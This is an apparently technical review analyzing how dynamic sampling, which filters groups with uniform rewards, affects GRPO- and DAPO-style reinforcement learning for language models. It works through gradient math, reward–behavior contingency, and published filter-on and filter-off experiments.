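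The correction requires P to be below 1, because no weight can restore a prompt that never appears. Importance weights can therefore correct GRESO's skipping but not a strict pass-rate band. Large weights also add noise, since a few prompts stand in for many. The proof leaves out clipping and the penalty for drifting from a reference model.

With DPPO, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on competition mathematics 2.37 times as fast as with plain GRPO. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 36.8%, against 33.4% for GRPO and 35.1% for GRESO. The method is meant to speed up training, but the proof gives no reason to expect higher accuracy than GRPO's, because an unbiased estimate from fewer prompts should match the full one on average and be noisier. About half of the gap over GRPO comes from one 30-problem competition, on which DPPO scored 17.5% and GRPO 7.5%. The results of adding DPPO to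 DAPO on grade-school problems are closer to what the theory predicts, since accuracy hardly changed (94.10% against 94.09%) and training took about half as long.

### Penalties that act in uniform groups

Filtering is also not neutral when the loss contains terms that do not depend on advantages, because these terms still affect the update when all responses in a group receive the same reward. The usual examples are GRPO's original KL penalty, which discourages drift from a reference model, and an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over more tokens. *ARES* (2025) points out that when the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, it is not multiplied by the group's advantages.

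Let h be the gradient of such a penalty for one group and β its coefficient. The expected updates are then

$$\text{no filter: } \mathbb{E}[\hat g] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}[h] \qquad\qquad \text{filter: } \frac{\mathbb{E}[\hat g]}{\bar\Phi} - \beta\,\mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{mixed}]$$

The filter enlarges the reward term and leaves the KL penalty about the same size. If 40% of groups are mixed and the penalty is similar in all groups, filtering shifts the balance between them as much as cutting β to 40% of its value. Filtering also removes the penalty on problems the model always solves, where it would otherwise keep the model near its old behavior.

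He et al. treat the same imbalance as a reason to filter. As uniform groups become more common in an unfiltered batch, the reward term shrinks and the other terms gain relative weight, which they thought could make training unstable. Their system has no KL penalty and automatically adjusts its entropy coefficient to keep entropy above a target. DAPO uses neither a KL penalty nor an entropy term, so this exception does not apply to it. For systems that use them, experiments that filter the penalty terms separately can test how much the imbalance matters.

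A length penalty raises a different problem because it is part of the reward, so rewards can differ even when every answer in a group is correct. In *DAPO*, the penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and grows to a full point at 20,480, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5 instead of 1. Suppose a group has eight correct rollouts, one of them this long and the rest unpenalized. GRPO gives the long rollout an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others +0.38, the same advantages as if the long answer were wrong and the other seven right. A penalty of 0.01 would produce the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference.

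DAPO's filter drops this group because all eight answers are correct, which also removes the group's strong pressure toward brevity. When the reward has more than one component, a filter is neutral only if it tests whether the rewards vary.

Some methods alter the advantages directly. *MGE-PO* (2026) adds an entropy-based correction that can differ between rollouts with the same outcome. After it recenters the advantages across the batch, a wrong answer in an all-wrong group can have a positive advantage. Dropping uniform groups would remove this effect too, whether or not it is useful.

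### Averaging over tokens and the Adam optimizer

Filtering lengthens the update by a factor that depends on what the trainer divides by. DAPO gives equal weight to every token instead of every rollout. Okonkwo and colleagues note that this changes how much each response counts, but uniform groups still contribute zero. In DAPO's published formula, the divisor is the number of tokens in the prompt's own group, so uniform groups do not affect the others and the update grows by a factor of 1/Φ̄, as before.

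He et al. divide by the number of tokens in the whole batch, so an unfiltered uniform group adds nothing to the numerator but adds all its tokens to the divisor. Suppose 40% of groups are mixed and uniform groups are twice as long, as they might be if most come from unsolved problems. Filtering then makes the update four times as large, compared with 2.5 times if all groups were the same length. Filtering does not change the direction of a batch's update, because the divisor is the same for every group in the batch.

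*Adaptive Group Policy Optimization* (2025) leaves uniform groups out of the batch average without replacing them. This gives the same expected update as refilling, because each remaining group is still a random draw from the mixed groups. However, the average covers fewer groups, so it is noisier. Refilling therefore only reduces noise, and a trainer can get the longer step without extra sampling.

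The longer step may not be worth much in any case. Adam, the optimizer on which DAPO's AdamW is based, moves each parameter by roughly

$$\text{learning rate} \times \frac{\text{running average of the gradient}}{\text{running root-mean-square of the gradient}}$$

A constant factor on every gradient therefore cancels. *CreditFilter* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) relies on this to design a method that weights individual tokens, and notes that it holds only when gradient-norm clipping is inactive.

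Adam does not fully cancel the effect of uniform groups, because these groups shrink the average gradient more than the noise. If a fraction Φ̄ of groups is mixed, the average gradient of an unfiltered batch is Φ̄ times that of a filtered one, while its noise is about √Φ̄ times as large. When noise dominates Adam's denominator, the average movement in the useful direction is √Φ̄ times its value with filtering. At 40% mixed groups, filtering multiplies that movement by about 1.6, compared with 2.5 under an optimizer that doesn't rescale. When noise is negligible, filtering does not increase Adam's movement.

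Adam also adapts slowly to changes in gradient size. At its usual setting, the denominator reflects roughly the last 1,000 updates, or about 60 batches in DAPO. If the share of mixed groups falls quickly, the denominator still reflects the earlier, larger gradients, so an unfiltered run takes steps that are too small for a while.

Adam cannot correct the relative weights of different parts of the loss. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) shows this for forecasting models trained on data sources with very different scales. Adam removed the overall inflation of the gradient, but the source with the largest scale still dominated training. By the same logic, Adam can largely offset the 1/Φ̄ factor from neutral filtering, but not the reweighting from a pass-rate band or the weaker influence of a KL penalty.

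### Whether filtering favors punishment over reward

Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, argue that dynamic sampling treats right and wrong answers unequally. Their theorem gives the average advantage of a rollout before and after filtering:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A \mid \text{correct, mixed}] = \frac{1}{1-p^{\,G-1}}\;\mathbb{E}[\hat A \mid \text{correct}]$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A \mid \text{incorrect, mixed}] = \frac{1}{1-(1-p)^{G-1}}\;\mathbb{E}[\hat A \mid \text{incorrect}]$$

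If a rollout is correct, its group is uniform only when the other G − 1 rollouts are also correct, which has probability p^(G−1). The rollout's advantage is then zero, and leaving out these zeros multiplies the average advantage by the factor shown. The same reasoning applies to incorrect rollouts. At a pass rate of 0.1 with groups of eight, the factors are 1.00 for correct rollouts and 1.92 for incorrect ones. Gan and colleagues conclude that on hard prompts, filtering teaches the model to avoid the wrong answers it has produced instead of exploiting its rare correct ones.

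The theorem is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it, because the factors describe averages per rollout and filtering also changes how many rollouts of each kind a group contains. The table shows the calculation for the paper's example, a pass rate of 0.1 with groups of eight.

| | Average over all groups | Average over mixed groups | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rollouts per group | 0.80 | 1.40 | 1.76 |
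| Advantage of each correct rollout | +2.09 | +2.09 | 1.00 |
| Total advantage of correct rollouts | +1.68 | +2.94 | 1.76 |
| Incorrect rollouts per group | 7.20 | 6.60 | 0.92 |
| Advantage of each incorrect rollout | −0.233 | −0.446 | 1.92 |
| Total advantage of incorrect rollouts | −1.68 | −2.94 | 1.76 |

The totals have to grow equally because advantages sum to zero in every group, mixed or uniform. No individual wrong answer receives a larger penalty than before. The average penalty nearly doubles only because filtering removes many wrong answers from all-wrong groups, each with an advantage of zero.

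*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows how a method could lose this balance. If every correct answer had the same fixed positive advantage and every wrong answer had an equal negative one, the positive and negative totals would differ whenever the numbers of correct and wrong answers differed. GRPO's formula prevents this imbalance, with or without filtering.

Correct and incorrect rollouts can have equal totals and still contribute unequally to progress. Given the average score vectors derived earlier, ∇p/p for correct rollouts and −∇p/(1 − p) for incorrect ones, correct rollouts account for a fraction 1 − p of the expected movement. At a pass rate of 0.1, that fraction is 90%, with or without the filter. Most of the expected learning on hard prompts therefore comes from the rare correct answers, which is close to the opposite of what Gan and colleagues infer.

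Their remedy, DA3PO, doubles the advantage of correct rollouts in every group with a sampled pass rate below 0.5. In expectation, the update still follows ∇p, but with 2 − p times the usual weight, so hard prompts get between 1.5 and 2 times their normal weight. Zhao and colleagues prove a related result for a rule that shrinks positive advantages on easy prompts. They show that when all tokens have equal weight, the rule changes the length of a prompt's expected update but not its direction.

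Gan and colleagues trained two models on DAPO's dataset for 200 steps with groups of 16 and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. Each column gives average accuracy when the advantages of correct rollouts on hard prompts are multiplied by the number in its heading, so the column headed 1 is ordinary DAPO.

| Model | 1 (DAPO) | 1.5 | 2 (DA3PO) | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.6% | 39.0% | 39.6% | 36.3% |
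| Qwen3-8B-Base | 41.5% | 44.9% | 46.9% | 44.5% |

Gains of about five points on both models are substantial. Gan and colleagues compared each method's best checkpoint and did not report how much results varied across repeated runs, but on the one benchmark they tracked during training, DA3PO stayed ahead throughout.

The results are evidence that extra weight on correct answers to hard problems helps, at least in this setting. Gan and colleagues applied the doubling only on top of dynamic sampling, so they can't tell whether it would help just as much without the filter, and the results are not evidence that filtering caused a problem. The size of the best multiplier also fits their explanation poorly. With groups of 16, undoing the asymmetry in their theorem would take a multiplier of 1.26 at a pass rate of 0.1 and 1.04 at 0.2, but DA3PO uses 2 for every pass rate below one half.

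### Whether filtering can leave only wrong answers

Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, argues that dynamic sampling may remove all the correct responses to a prompt and leave only inferior ones. The least bad of these would then score above the group's average and receive a positive advantage, so training would reinforce a poor answer.

DAPO's rule does not allow this, because it keeps or drops whole groups rather than single answers. If rewards depend only on correctness, every wrong answer in a kept group scores below the group's mean and has a negative advantage. The misreading may come from the line "Filter out o_i" in DAPO's pseudocode, since o_i stands for a single output elsewhere. In both the text and the formula of *DAPO*, the filter applies to prompts with an accuracy of 0 or 1.

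Wrong answers can receive positive advantages when the reward includes a length penalty. In an all-wrong group where some answers exceed the length limit, the shorter wrong answers score above average, and GRPO without a filter would reinforce them. DAPO's filter drops such groups, so it removes the most obvious case of the harm Lian describes. A few cases remain in mixed groups, for example when one answer is correct, one is wrong and short, and six are wrong and too long.

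Lian illustrates the argument with a toy model that has a single parameter and solves a prompt most reliably when the parameter matches it. Moving the parameter toward one prompt makes the model worse at others. This can also happen in real training, but keeping an always-solved prompt does not prevent it under GRPO's reward term, because the prompt's advantages are zero whether or not the filter drops it. Only a separate term, such as a KL penalty, would help preserve performance on that prompt, and DAPO has no such term. Lian's experimental finding that DAPO did better with the filter off therefore needs another explanation.

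## Mathematical analysis of how far reward depends on behavior

Filtering strengthens the link between reward and behavior across a batch because it removes prompts on which every response received the same reward. It does not change the link within each remaining prompt, and a group-relative update depends only on that link.

### Measuring contingency

Take a behavior that each rollout either shows or doesn't, such as checking the answer before giving it. Its contingency is

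$$\Delta P = P(\text{reward} \mid \text{behavior}) - P(\text{reward} \mid \text{no behavior})$$

The value runs from −1 to 1, and zero means reward is equally likely with or without the action. Psychologists use the same measure. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) had students press keys to earn coins. During training, pressing earned coins with probability 0.6 and not pressing earned none, so the contingency was 0.6. In the test blocks, pressing still earned coins with probability 0.6, but not pressing earned them with probability 0.9. This lowered the contingency to −0.3 and made pressing the worse choice.

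### How contingency enters the update

Suppose the model checks its work with probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is a parameter that affects nothing else. Let B be 1 if the model checks its work in a rollout and 0 otherwise. The rollout's score, the derivative of its log-probability with respect to z, is then B − q.

Han and Hu (2026) explain in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that, for a fixed prompt, the policy gradient equals the covariance of reward and score. They also prove that subtracting the group's mean reward gives the standard sample estimate of this covariance, apart from a factor of (G − 1)/G that the learning rate can absorb. Subtracting the constant q from B does not change its covariance with R, so the average step in z is proportional to Cov(R, B).

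Write P₁ for the probability of reward with checking and P₀ for the probability without it. Then E[RB] = qP₁ and E[R] = qP₁ + (1 − q)P₀, which gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(R,B) = \mathbb{E}[RB] - \mathbb{E}[R]\,\mathbb{E}[B] = q(1-q)\,(P_1 - P_0) = q(1-q)\,\Delta P$$

The step therefore has the same sign as the contingency. The factor q(1 − q) is largest, at 0.25, when half the rollouts check, and falls to about 0.01 when one in a hundred does. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived the equivalent formula for a model that gives either good or bad answers. They point out that the probability itself changes in proportion to the square of this factor, because a change in z has little effect on a probability near 0 or 1. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the size of the step but not its average direction on a given prompt.

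The same covariance connects contingency to the contrast between correct and incorrect rollouts. For this one parameter, the expected contrast is the share of correct rollouts that checked minus the share of incorrect ones that did:

$$\text{contrast} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,B)}{p(1-p)} \qquad\qquad \text{contingency} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,B)}{q(1-q)}$$

The contingency and the contrast always have the same sign but can differ in size. If the model checks 10% of the time, and solves the prompt 75% of the time when it checks and 25% of the time when it doesn't, the contingency is 0.5 and the contrast is 0.21.

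In a real model, a behavior such as checking involves many tokens and parameters. Han and Hu write the gradient as a sum over tokens, each term being the covariance between a token's score and the expected reward, given the text so far. The model samples each token at random given that text, much as an experimenter assigns treatments at random, so on average the update reflects the effect of the token choice itself, at least while the rollouts are sampled from the model being trained.

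Simple comparisons of finished rollouts lack this protection. *CodeMidas* (2026), a project that turns existing code into training tasks for coding agents, compared rollouts from the same task and the same stage of training. Rollouts in which the agent wrote and ran its own checks passed 4.2 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 6.6), a contingency of about 0.04. An agent may be more likely to test a program that already runs, so checking may have caused only part of the difference.

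If half the rollouts checked, a contingency of 0.042 would give an average step of about 0.01. Changes in behavior during training also did not closely follow the measured contingencies. The number of distinct checking commands rose from 2.03 to 2.53 per rollout. The number of search and read calls before the first edit rose from 27.2 to 40.1, although rollouts with more of these calls passed only 0.7 points more often, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

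### A pool of three prompts

In a hypothetical dataset of three prompts, the model always solves the first and never solves the second. It solves the third 75% of the time when it checks its work and 25% of the time when it doesn't. It checks its work in half of its rollouts on each prompt.

| | Reward with checking | Reward without checking | Contingency | Average step, q(1 − q)ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
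| Always solved | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Never solved | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sometimes solved | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| All three pooled | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.042 |
| Pooled after filtering | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

Pooled contingency triples, from 0.17 to 0.5, but checking is exactly as useful on the third prompt as it was before. The average step also triples, which is the 1/Φ̄ enlargement from the previous section. (The third prompt has an overall pass rate of 0.5, so fewer than 1% of its groups of eight are uniform, and the table leaves those out.)

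In a typical group from the third prompt, four rollouts check and three of those are correct. The other four don't check, and one of those is correct. The mean reward is 0.5, so before any division, each correct rollout has an advantage of +0.5 and each incorrect one has −0.5. Multiplying each advantage by B − q and averaging over the eight rollouts gives 0.125. Groups from the other two prompts give zero with or without the filter.

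Psychologists deliberately make the opposite change in contingency degradation. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* describes how the experimenter adds rewards that arrive whatever the subject does, which lowers ΔP. Always-solved prompts lower ΔP pooled across prompts in the same way. But group-relative training compares rewards only within a prompt, so rewards on always-solved prompts don't obscure how reward depends on behavior on other prompts. This difference limits what animal experiments on contingency can show about filtering.

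### A learner with no baseline

Filtering matters more if the training method multiplies each score by the raw reward. Suppose six of the eight rollouts on the always-solved prompt happen to check. All eight earn a reward of 1, so the average of B − q is 6/8 − 1/2, and z moves by 0.25 toward checking. If only two had checked, z would have moved by 0.25 the other way. The update reinforces whatever the rollouts did more often than usual. If wrong answers earn a reward of −1, the update on a never-solved prompt discourages whatever the rollouts did more often than usual.

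*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) separates the effects of rewarding correct answers and penalizing incorrect ones by replacing the group mean with a constant baseline. A baseline of 0 leaves only the rewards, and a baseline of 1 leaves only the penalties. A constant baseline does not change the average update, so according to the paper, both versions should learn much as standard GRPO does when batches are large.

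The random updates average to zero, but they are large. For one always-solved group of eight, their standard deviation is √(0.25/8), or about 0.18, which is more than the average update of 0.125 from the prompt on which checking helps. Dropping uniform groups would remove this noise, which does not arise with a group-mean baseline.

Without a baseline, dropping always-solved groups would also reweight the prompts. With rewards of 0 or 1, a correct rollout contributes to the gradient unless the filter drops its group, which happens when the other G − 1 rollouts are also correct. Filtering therefore multiplies a prompt's weight by 1 − p^(G−1), where p is the prompt's pass rate, apart from a factor that is the same for all prompts. With groups of eight, this is 0.52 at a pass rate of 0.9 and almost exactly 1 at a pass rate of 0.1. Filtering would therefore shift training toward harder problems,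 whereas under a group-mean baseline it leaves the objective unchanged.

The averaging also depends on fresh data. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) notes that a baseline can change the average update when the data come from an earlier version of the model and the trainer doesn't correct for this. Trainers usually correct by weighting each rollout or token by how much its probability has changed. Han and Hu show that if the trainer also caps those weights, as clipping does, adding a constant to every reward can change the average update. Every rollout in an all-correct group gets the same reward, so without a baseline the group could push the model in a consistent direction unrelated to success.

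### Intermediate pass rates and contingency

A prompt that the model sometimes solves leaves room for contingency but does not guarantee any. If half the rollouts show a behavior, the pass rate is the average of P₁ and P₀. When p is at most one half, the gap between them is largest if the model never succeeds without the behavior. In that case P₀ is 0 and P₁ is 2p. When p is above one half, the gap is largest if the model always succeeds with it, so P₁ is 1 and P₀ is 2p − 1. The limit is therefore

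$$\Delta P_{\max} = 2\min(p,\;1-p)$$

At a pass rate of 0.1 or 0.9 the contingency can't exceed 0.2, and at 0.5 it can reach 1. It can also be zero at any pass rate. Suppose a coin flip determines the reward, regardless of the answer. The pass rate is then 0.5, the reward has the largest variance possible for a binary reward, and 99.2% of groups of eight are mixed. Dynamic sampling would keep nearly all of these groups, even though the contingency is zero for every behavior and the average update is zero.

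The variance of the reward has two parts:

$$p(1-p) = q(1-q)\,\Delta P^2 + \text{variance that the behavior does not explain}$$

For the sometimes-solved prompt, the total is 0.25 and checking accounts for 0.0625, or a quarter of it. The rest may come from other behaviors or from chance. A filter on pass rates responds only to the total.

Rad and colleagues describe faulty verifiers with a quantity of the same form, the share of correct answers the verifier accepts minus the share of incorrect answers it accepts. This difference measures how far reward depends on correctness. In their model, accuracy rises when the difference is positive, falls when it is negative, and has no systematic trend when it is zero. Training experiments with random and faulty rewards can test this prediction.

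The limit of 2 min(p, 1 − p) applies only to behaviors that appear in half the rollouts. For a behavior that appears in a fraction q of rollouts, the limit is the smaller of p/q and (1 − p)/(1 − q), so a rare behavior can have a high contingency on a very hard prompt. Suppose the model uses a particular substitution in 2% of its rollouts, and the substitution always solves the problem while nothing else does. The pass rate is then 0.02 and the contingency is 1. Dynamic sampling with groups of eight would keep about 15% of this prompt's groups. A pass-rate band from 0.2 to 0.8 would keep about 1%, because a group would need at least two correct rollouts. A band meant to select prompts with informative rewards can therefore exclude prompts where success depends entirely on one behavior.

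### Long reasoning on hard prompts

Pooled contingency can even have the wrong sign. If long reasoning raises a model's chance of success by 20 percentage points on both a hard prompt and an easy one, but the model reasons at length more often on the hard prompt, the pooled data can show long reasoning succeeding less often.

| | Rollouts with long reasoning | Success with long reasoning | Success with short reasoning | Contingency |
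|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompt | 80% | 0.30 | 0.10 | +0.20 |
| Easy prompt | 20% | 0.90 | 0.70 | +0.20 |
| Both pooled | 50% | 0.42 | 0.58 | −0.16 |

Most long rollouts come from the hard prompt, so long reasoning appears to lower the chance of success. The pass rates are 0.26 and 0.74, so in about 9% of each prompt's groups of eight, all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail. Filtering out these groups changes the pooled contingency only from −0.16 to about −0.13.

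Comparing rollouts within each prompt removes the problem. The covariance of reward and long reasoning is 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.032 on each prompt, so both prompts push the model toward long reasoning. The pooled covariance is −0.04 because the difference between the prompts adds −0.072. Subtracting each group's mean reward removes this between-prompt term from every update. A policy gradient without a baseline also has the correct sign on average, because the score measures each rollout relative to the model's usual behavior on that prompt, but the difference in difficulty adds noise.

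In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 answers per question from ten models, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. For each question, they subtracted the average length and average correctness from each answer's values, then correlated the differences. They excluded questions that a model always or never solved, because correctness doesn't vary among its answers to them. For most models, shorter answers to a question were more often correct, as were answers in which a smaller share of the text reviewed earlier steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception on mathematics, where more review was associated with higher accuracy.

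Two other papers fit this pattern. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found a strong negative correlation between length and accuracy across questions, which difficulty alone could explain. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared answers to the same question and found that the correct ones were typically shorter, even though harder questions needed longer thinking overall. So the positive contingency in the example above is probably not typical of length in these models. A rollout may also be long because an early mistake led the model to keep searching, so these correlations don't show that shortening an answer would improve it.

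### Selection by luck

The pass rate of a kept group is a misleading guide to the prompt's difficulty. If a model solves a prompt 2% of the time, a group of eight is mixed about 15% of the time. Any mixed group has at least one correct rollout in eight, so whenever the filter keeps this prompt, its sampled pass rate is at least 12.5%. The average over kept groups is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{k}{G}\,\Big|\,\text{mixed}\Big] = \frac{p\,(1-p^{\,G-1})}{1-p^G-(1-p)^G}$$

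| True pass rate | Chance of being kept, G = 8 | Average sampled pass rate when kept, G = 8 | Average sampled pass rate when kept, G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 15% | 13% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 18% | 12% |
| 0.3 | 94% | 32% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 50% | 50% |

The error is reversed for easy prompts, so a prompt with a pass rate of 0.98 averages 87% in the groups that the filter keeps. The error is serious only when the pass rate is close to 0 or 1. Someone who took the 13% at face value would expect the prompt's next group to be mixed about two times in three, but the true chance is 15%.

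Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, analyzed this effect for advantages that are not divided by the standard deviation. They proved that in mixed groups the average advantage is lower than the true pass rate would give on hard prompts and higher on easy ones. They also state that this bias is absent before mixed groups are selected. They conclude that training gives too little weight to correct answers on hard prompts, and they propose a correction that increases that weight.

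Selection accounts for very little of that shortfall. At a pass rate of 0.02, a correct rollout should have an advantage of 0.98, but in a mixed group of eight it averages 0.86. The ratio is 7/8, or (G − 1)/G, because each rollout is counted in its own group's mean. Bay and Yearick show that this factor applies to every rollout on every prompt, so it can't shift weight between them. Selection mostly affects the incorrect rollouts, whose average advantage goes from −0.02 to −0.13, for the same reason as in the theorem of Gan and colleagues. Removing uniform groups doesn't create a need for extra weight on hard prompts, though that weight may still improve training.

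Luck in which groups are kept also makes reward appear to depend more on a behavior than it does. Suppose half the rollouts check their work, and checking raises the chance of success from 1% to 3%. In kept groups of eight, about 19% of the rollouts that check succeed, against 7% of those that don't, so a true difference of 2 percentage points appears as 12. If checking made no difference, the apparent difference would still be zero on average, because the filter depends only on rewards.

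On a prompt this hard, a single kept group usually has one correct rollout, and the update makes everything in that rollout more likely, including steps that didn't contribute to its success. Later groups tend to cancel the effect on those irrelevant steps, but slowly, because so few of them contain both correct and incorrect rollouts.

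## Training experiments with the filter on and off

Dropping uniform groups clearly helped when the training method had no group baseline. With a group baseline, results ranged from a large gain to a small loss. Much of that spread probably comes from other things that changed with the filter, such as the effective batch size, the step length or the influence of regularization. Few of these experiments included repeated runs, so small differences between them are weak evidence.

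### DAPO's gain of eight points

The best-known result in favor of the filter comes from *DAPO*. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model, on about 17,000 math problems with integer answers, using GRPO's group baseline and groups of 16 answers. They added their changes one at a time and tested each version on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 competition, averaging over 32 answers per problem.

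| Version | Score on AIME 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 | |
| + no loss on answers that hit the length limit | 36 | +6 |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38 | +2 |
| + gradual penalty for very long answers | 41 | +3 |
| + equal weight for every token | 42 | +1 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 | +8 |

Random variation in the sampled answers can't explain a gain of eight points. Each score is based on 960 answers, so its standard error is at most 1.6 points, or 2.3 points for the difference between two scores. Variation between training runs is harder to rule out, because the paper reports no repeated runs. Eight points is 2.4 problems out of 30, so a run that by chance learned to solve two or three more problems would show a similar gain. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) left AIME 2024 out of their evaluation in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* because they found the benchmark's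 trend very noisy for every algorithm they tried.

The eight points also measure the filter's effect in a system that already had the other changes, and the filter might have helped more or less if it had been added earlier. The higher clipping limit keeps the model's answers more varied, which should make mixed groups more common, so the filter would remove fewer prompts. But a stronger model also solves more prompts on every attempt, and the filter removes those. Yu and colleagues also tried the filter on a baseline setting, where training reached the same performance in fewer steps, so its benefit does not depend entirely on being added last.

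The filter reduces the number of training steps, but it may not reduce the total number of rollouts, because the system must sample more groups to replace those it discards. If half the groups are uniform, a filtered step needs twice as many rollouts, so the filter saves rollouts only if it cuts the number of steps by more than half. The filtered run still took less time, despite the extra sampling.

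A comparison with equal sampling would be more informative. Under a group baseline, averaging the 512 mixed groups out of 1,024 gives an update in the same direction as averaging all 1,024, but twice as large, so refilling mainly provides a larger batch. The table lacks the natural control for DAPO's last row, an unfiltered run with a larger batch and a suitable learning rate.

### Filtering without a group baseline

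Xiong and colleagues tested the filter under Reinforce, a basic policy-gradient method that multiplies each rollout's score vector by its reward without subtracting a baseline. Correct answers earned +1 and wrong ones −1. Each iteration used 1,024 prompts from a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems, with four rollouts per prompt.

For a group with k correct rollouts out of G, the Reinforce update has two parts:

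$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i R_i s_i = 2\,\frac{k(G-k)}{G^2}\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-) + \bar R\,\bar s$$

Here s_i is a rollout's score vector, R̄ is the group's mean reward and s̄ is the mean score vector of the group's rollouts. The first part contrasts correct and incorrect rollouts. The second part pushes every rollout in the group the same way, whether or not it is correct. Subtracting the group's mean reward removes the second part.

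In a uniform group, the contrast is zero and R̄ is +1 or −1, so only the second part, the indiscriminate push, remains. In a mixed group of four, R̄ is −0.5, 0 or +0.5. The filter therefore removes the groups with no contrast and the strongest indiscriminate push.

The Reinforce experiment by Xiong and colleagues is the closest available test of removing prompts on which reward does not depend on behavior. Groups whose responses all get the same reward change the model under Reinforce, whereas under GRPO their advantages are already zero. The test is still indirect, because it measured accuracy and not how far reward depended on any particular behavior.

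Xiong and colleagues trained LLaMA-3.2-3B-instruct, a small open model from Meta, with all-wrong and all-correct groups removed separately. Removing all-wrong groups substantially raised accuracy on the training problems, while removing all-correct groups did not help much. Removing both, a version they named Reinforce-Rej, gave slightly better reward and kept the model's token probabilities from narrowing too quickly. Also dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards added little.

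They then compared full training methods on three mathematics benchmarks, after tuning each method's settings. The table gives average accuracy over 16 answers per problem.

| Method | Treatment of uniform groups | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| Reinforce | Both kinds change the model | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| GRPO | Both kinds have zero advantage | 56.3% | 28.4% |
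| Reinforce-Rej | The filter drops both kinds | 56.4% | 28.5% |
| RAFT++ | Training uses only correct answers | 56.1% | 27.6% |

Filtering alone closed the whole gap between Reinforce and GRPO, which was 2.4 points on one model and 4.2 on the other. The 0.1-point difference between GRPO and Reinforce-Rej, the filtered version of Reinforce, is too small to matter, and each is ahead on some benchmarks. Xiong and colleagues don't say how many times they repeated each run, but the same pattern appeared on both models.

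Training went better with the filter, even though it discards some useful signal. Making wrong answers less likely raises the pass rate on average, so an all-wrong group carries some signal. By the previous section's calculation for a learner with no baseline, ordinary Reinforce with these rewards weights the gradient of every prompt's pass rate by 2. With groups of four, dropping uniform groups lowers the weight to 1.75 at a pass rate of 0.5 and to 1.27 at 0.1 or 0.9. The noise and instability from uniform groups apparently outweighed the benefit of this signal.

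It's less clear why all-wrong groups did so much more harm than all-correct ones. Xiong and colleagues suggest that penalizing wrong answers is less stable than reinforcing right ones. A penalty lowers the probability of the sampled answer without specifying what should replace it. All-wrong groups may also have been more common, since the LLaMA model started with low accuracy. The result for RAFT++ fits either explanation, because it trains on every correct answer, including those from all-correct groups, and came within a point of GRPO. Wrong answers were still useful, though. RAFT++ learned faster at first, but its answers quickly lost variety, its progress slowed after about 100 iterations, and GRPO overtook it.

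One result does not fit Xiong and colleagues' explanation that GRPO's gains come from implicitly filtering uniform groups. They also tried Reinforce with the group mean subtracted, which, like GRPO, sets every advantage in a uniform group to zero. By their explanation, this should have worked about as well as the filter, but it did not improve reward, and the model drifted further from its starting point. GRPO differs from this version mainly in dividing by the standard deviation, which had little effect when added to the filter. Chance differences between runs or differences in step length could explain the result. Until someone repeats the comparison, the averages on two models are better evidence than the ranking of individual variants.

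### Two experiments on the Countdown game

In the Countdown game, the player combines given numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target. Lian trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on it using DAPO with groups of eight, and got better results without dynamic sampling, DAPO's filter. Accuracy peaked around step 75, and the run with the filter then fell behind the run without it. The filter also added more than 25% to the time per step, so it would have had to reduce the number of steps by at least a fifth to avoid lengthening training.

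Lian's main evidence of a problem is that the filtered run had a higher training objective but no higher accuracy. The objective is higher partly because uniform groups contribute zero to both the objective and its gradient, so leaving them out raises the average whenever it is positive. This part of the increase doesn't show whether the model is learning the wrong thing.

Lian also tested the trained models on four general benchmarks, where DAPO without dynamic sampling scored highest. On grade-school mathematics, it scored 53.3%, compared with 50.8% for GRPO and 48.4% for the untrained model. The comparison doesn't include DAPO with dynamic sampling, so it shows an advantage over GRPO but doesn't show whether turning the filter off helped.

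The accuracy curves are still evidence against the filter on this task. If they reflect more than chance, a plausible cause is that filtering moves the model further per step. This could speed up learning early but cause overtraining once a small model has learned most of what it can from a narrow game. Training the filtered run with a lower learning rate would test this.

Liu got the opposite result on the same game in *Active RLOO*, a Stanford student project. RLOO compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others in its group, which is the same as subtracting the group mean, up to a constant factor. With groups of four, the share of uniform groups rose from about 22% to about 60% over 100 training steps. At those rates, a system that refilled its batches would need to generate 1.3 groups for each one it kept at the start and 2.5 at the end. Filtering modestly improved the accuracy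 of single answers.

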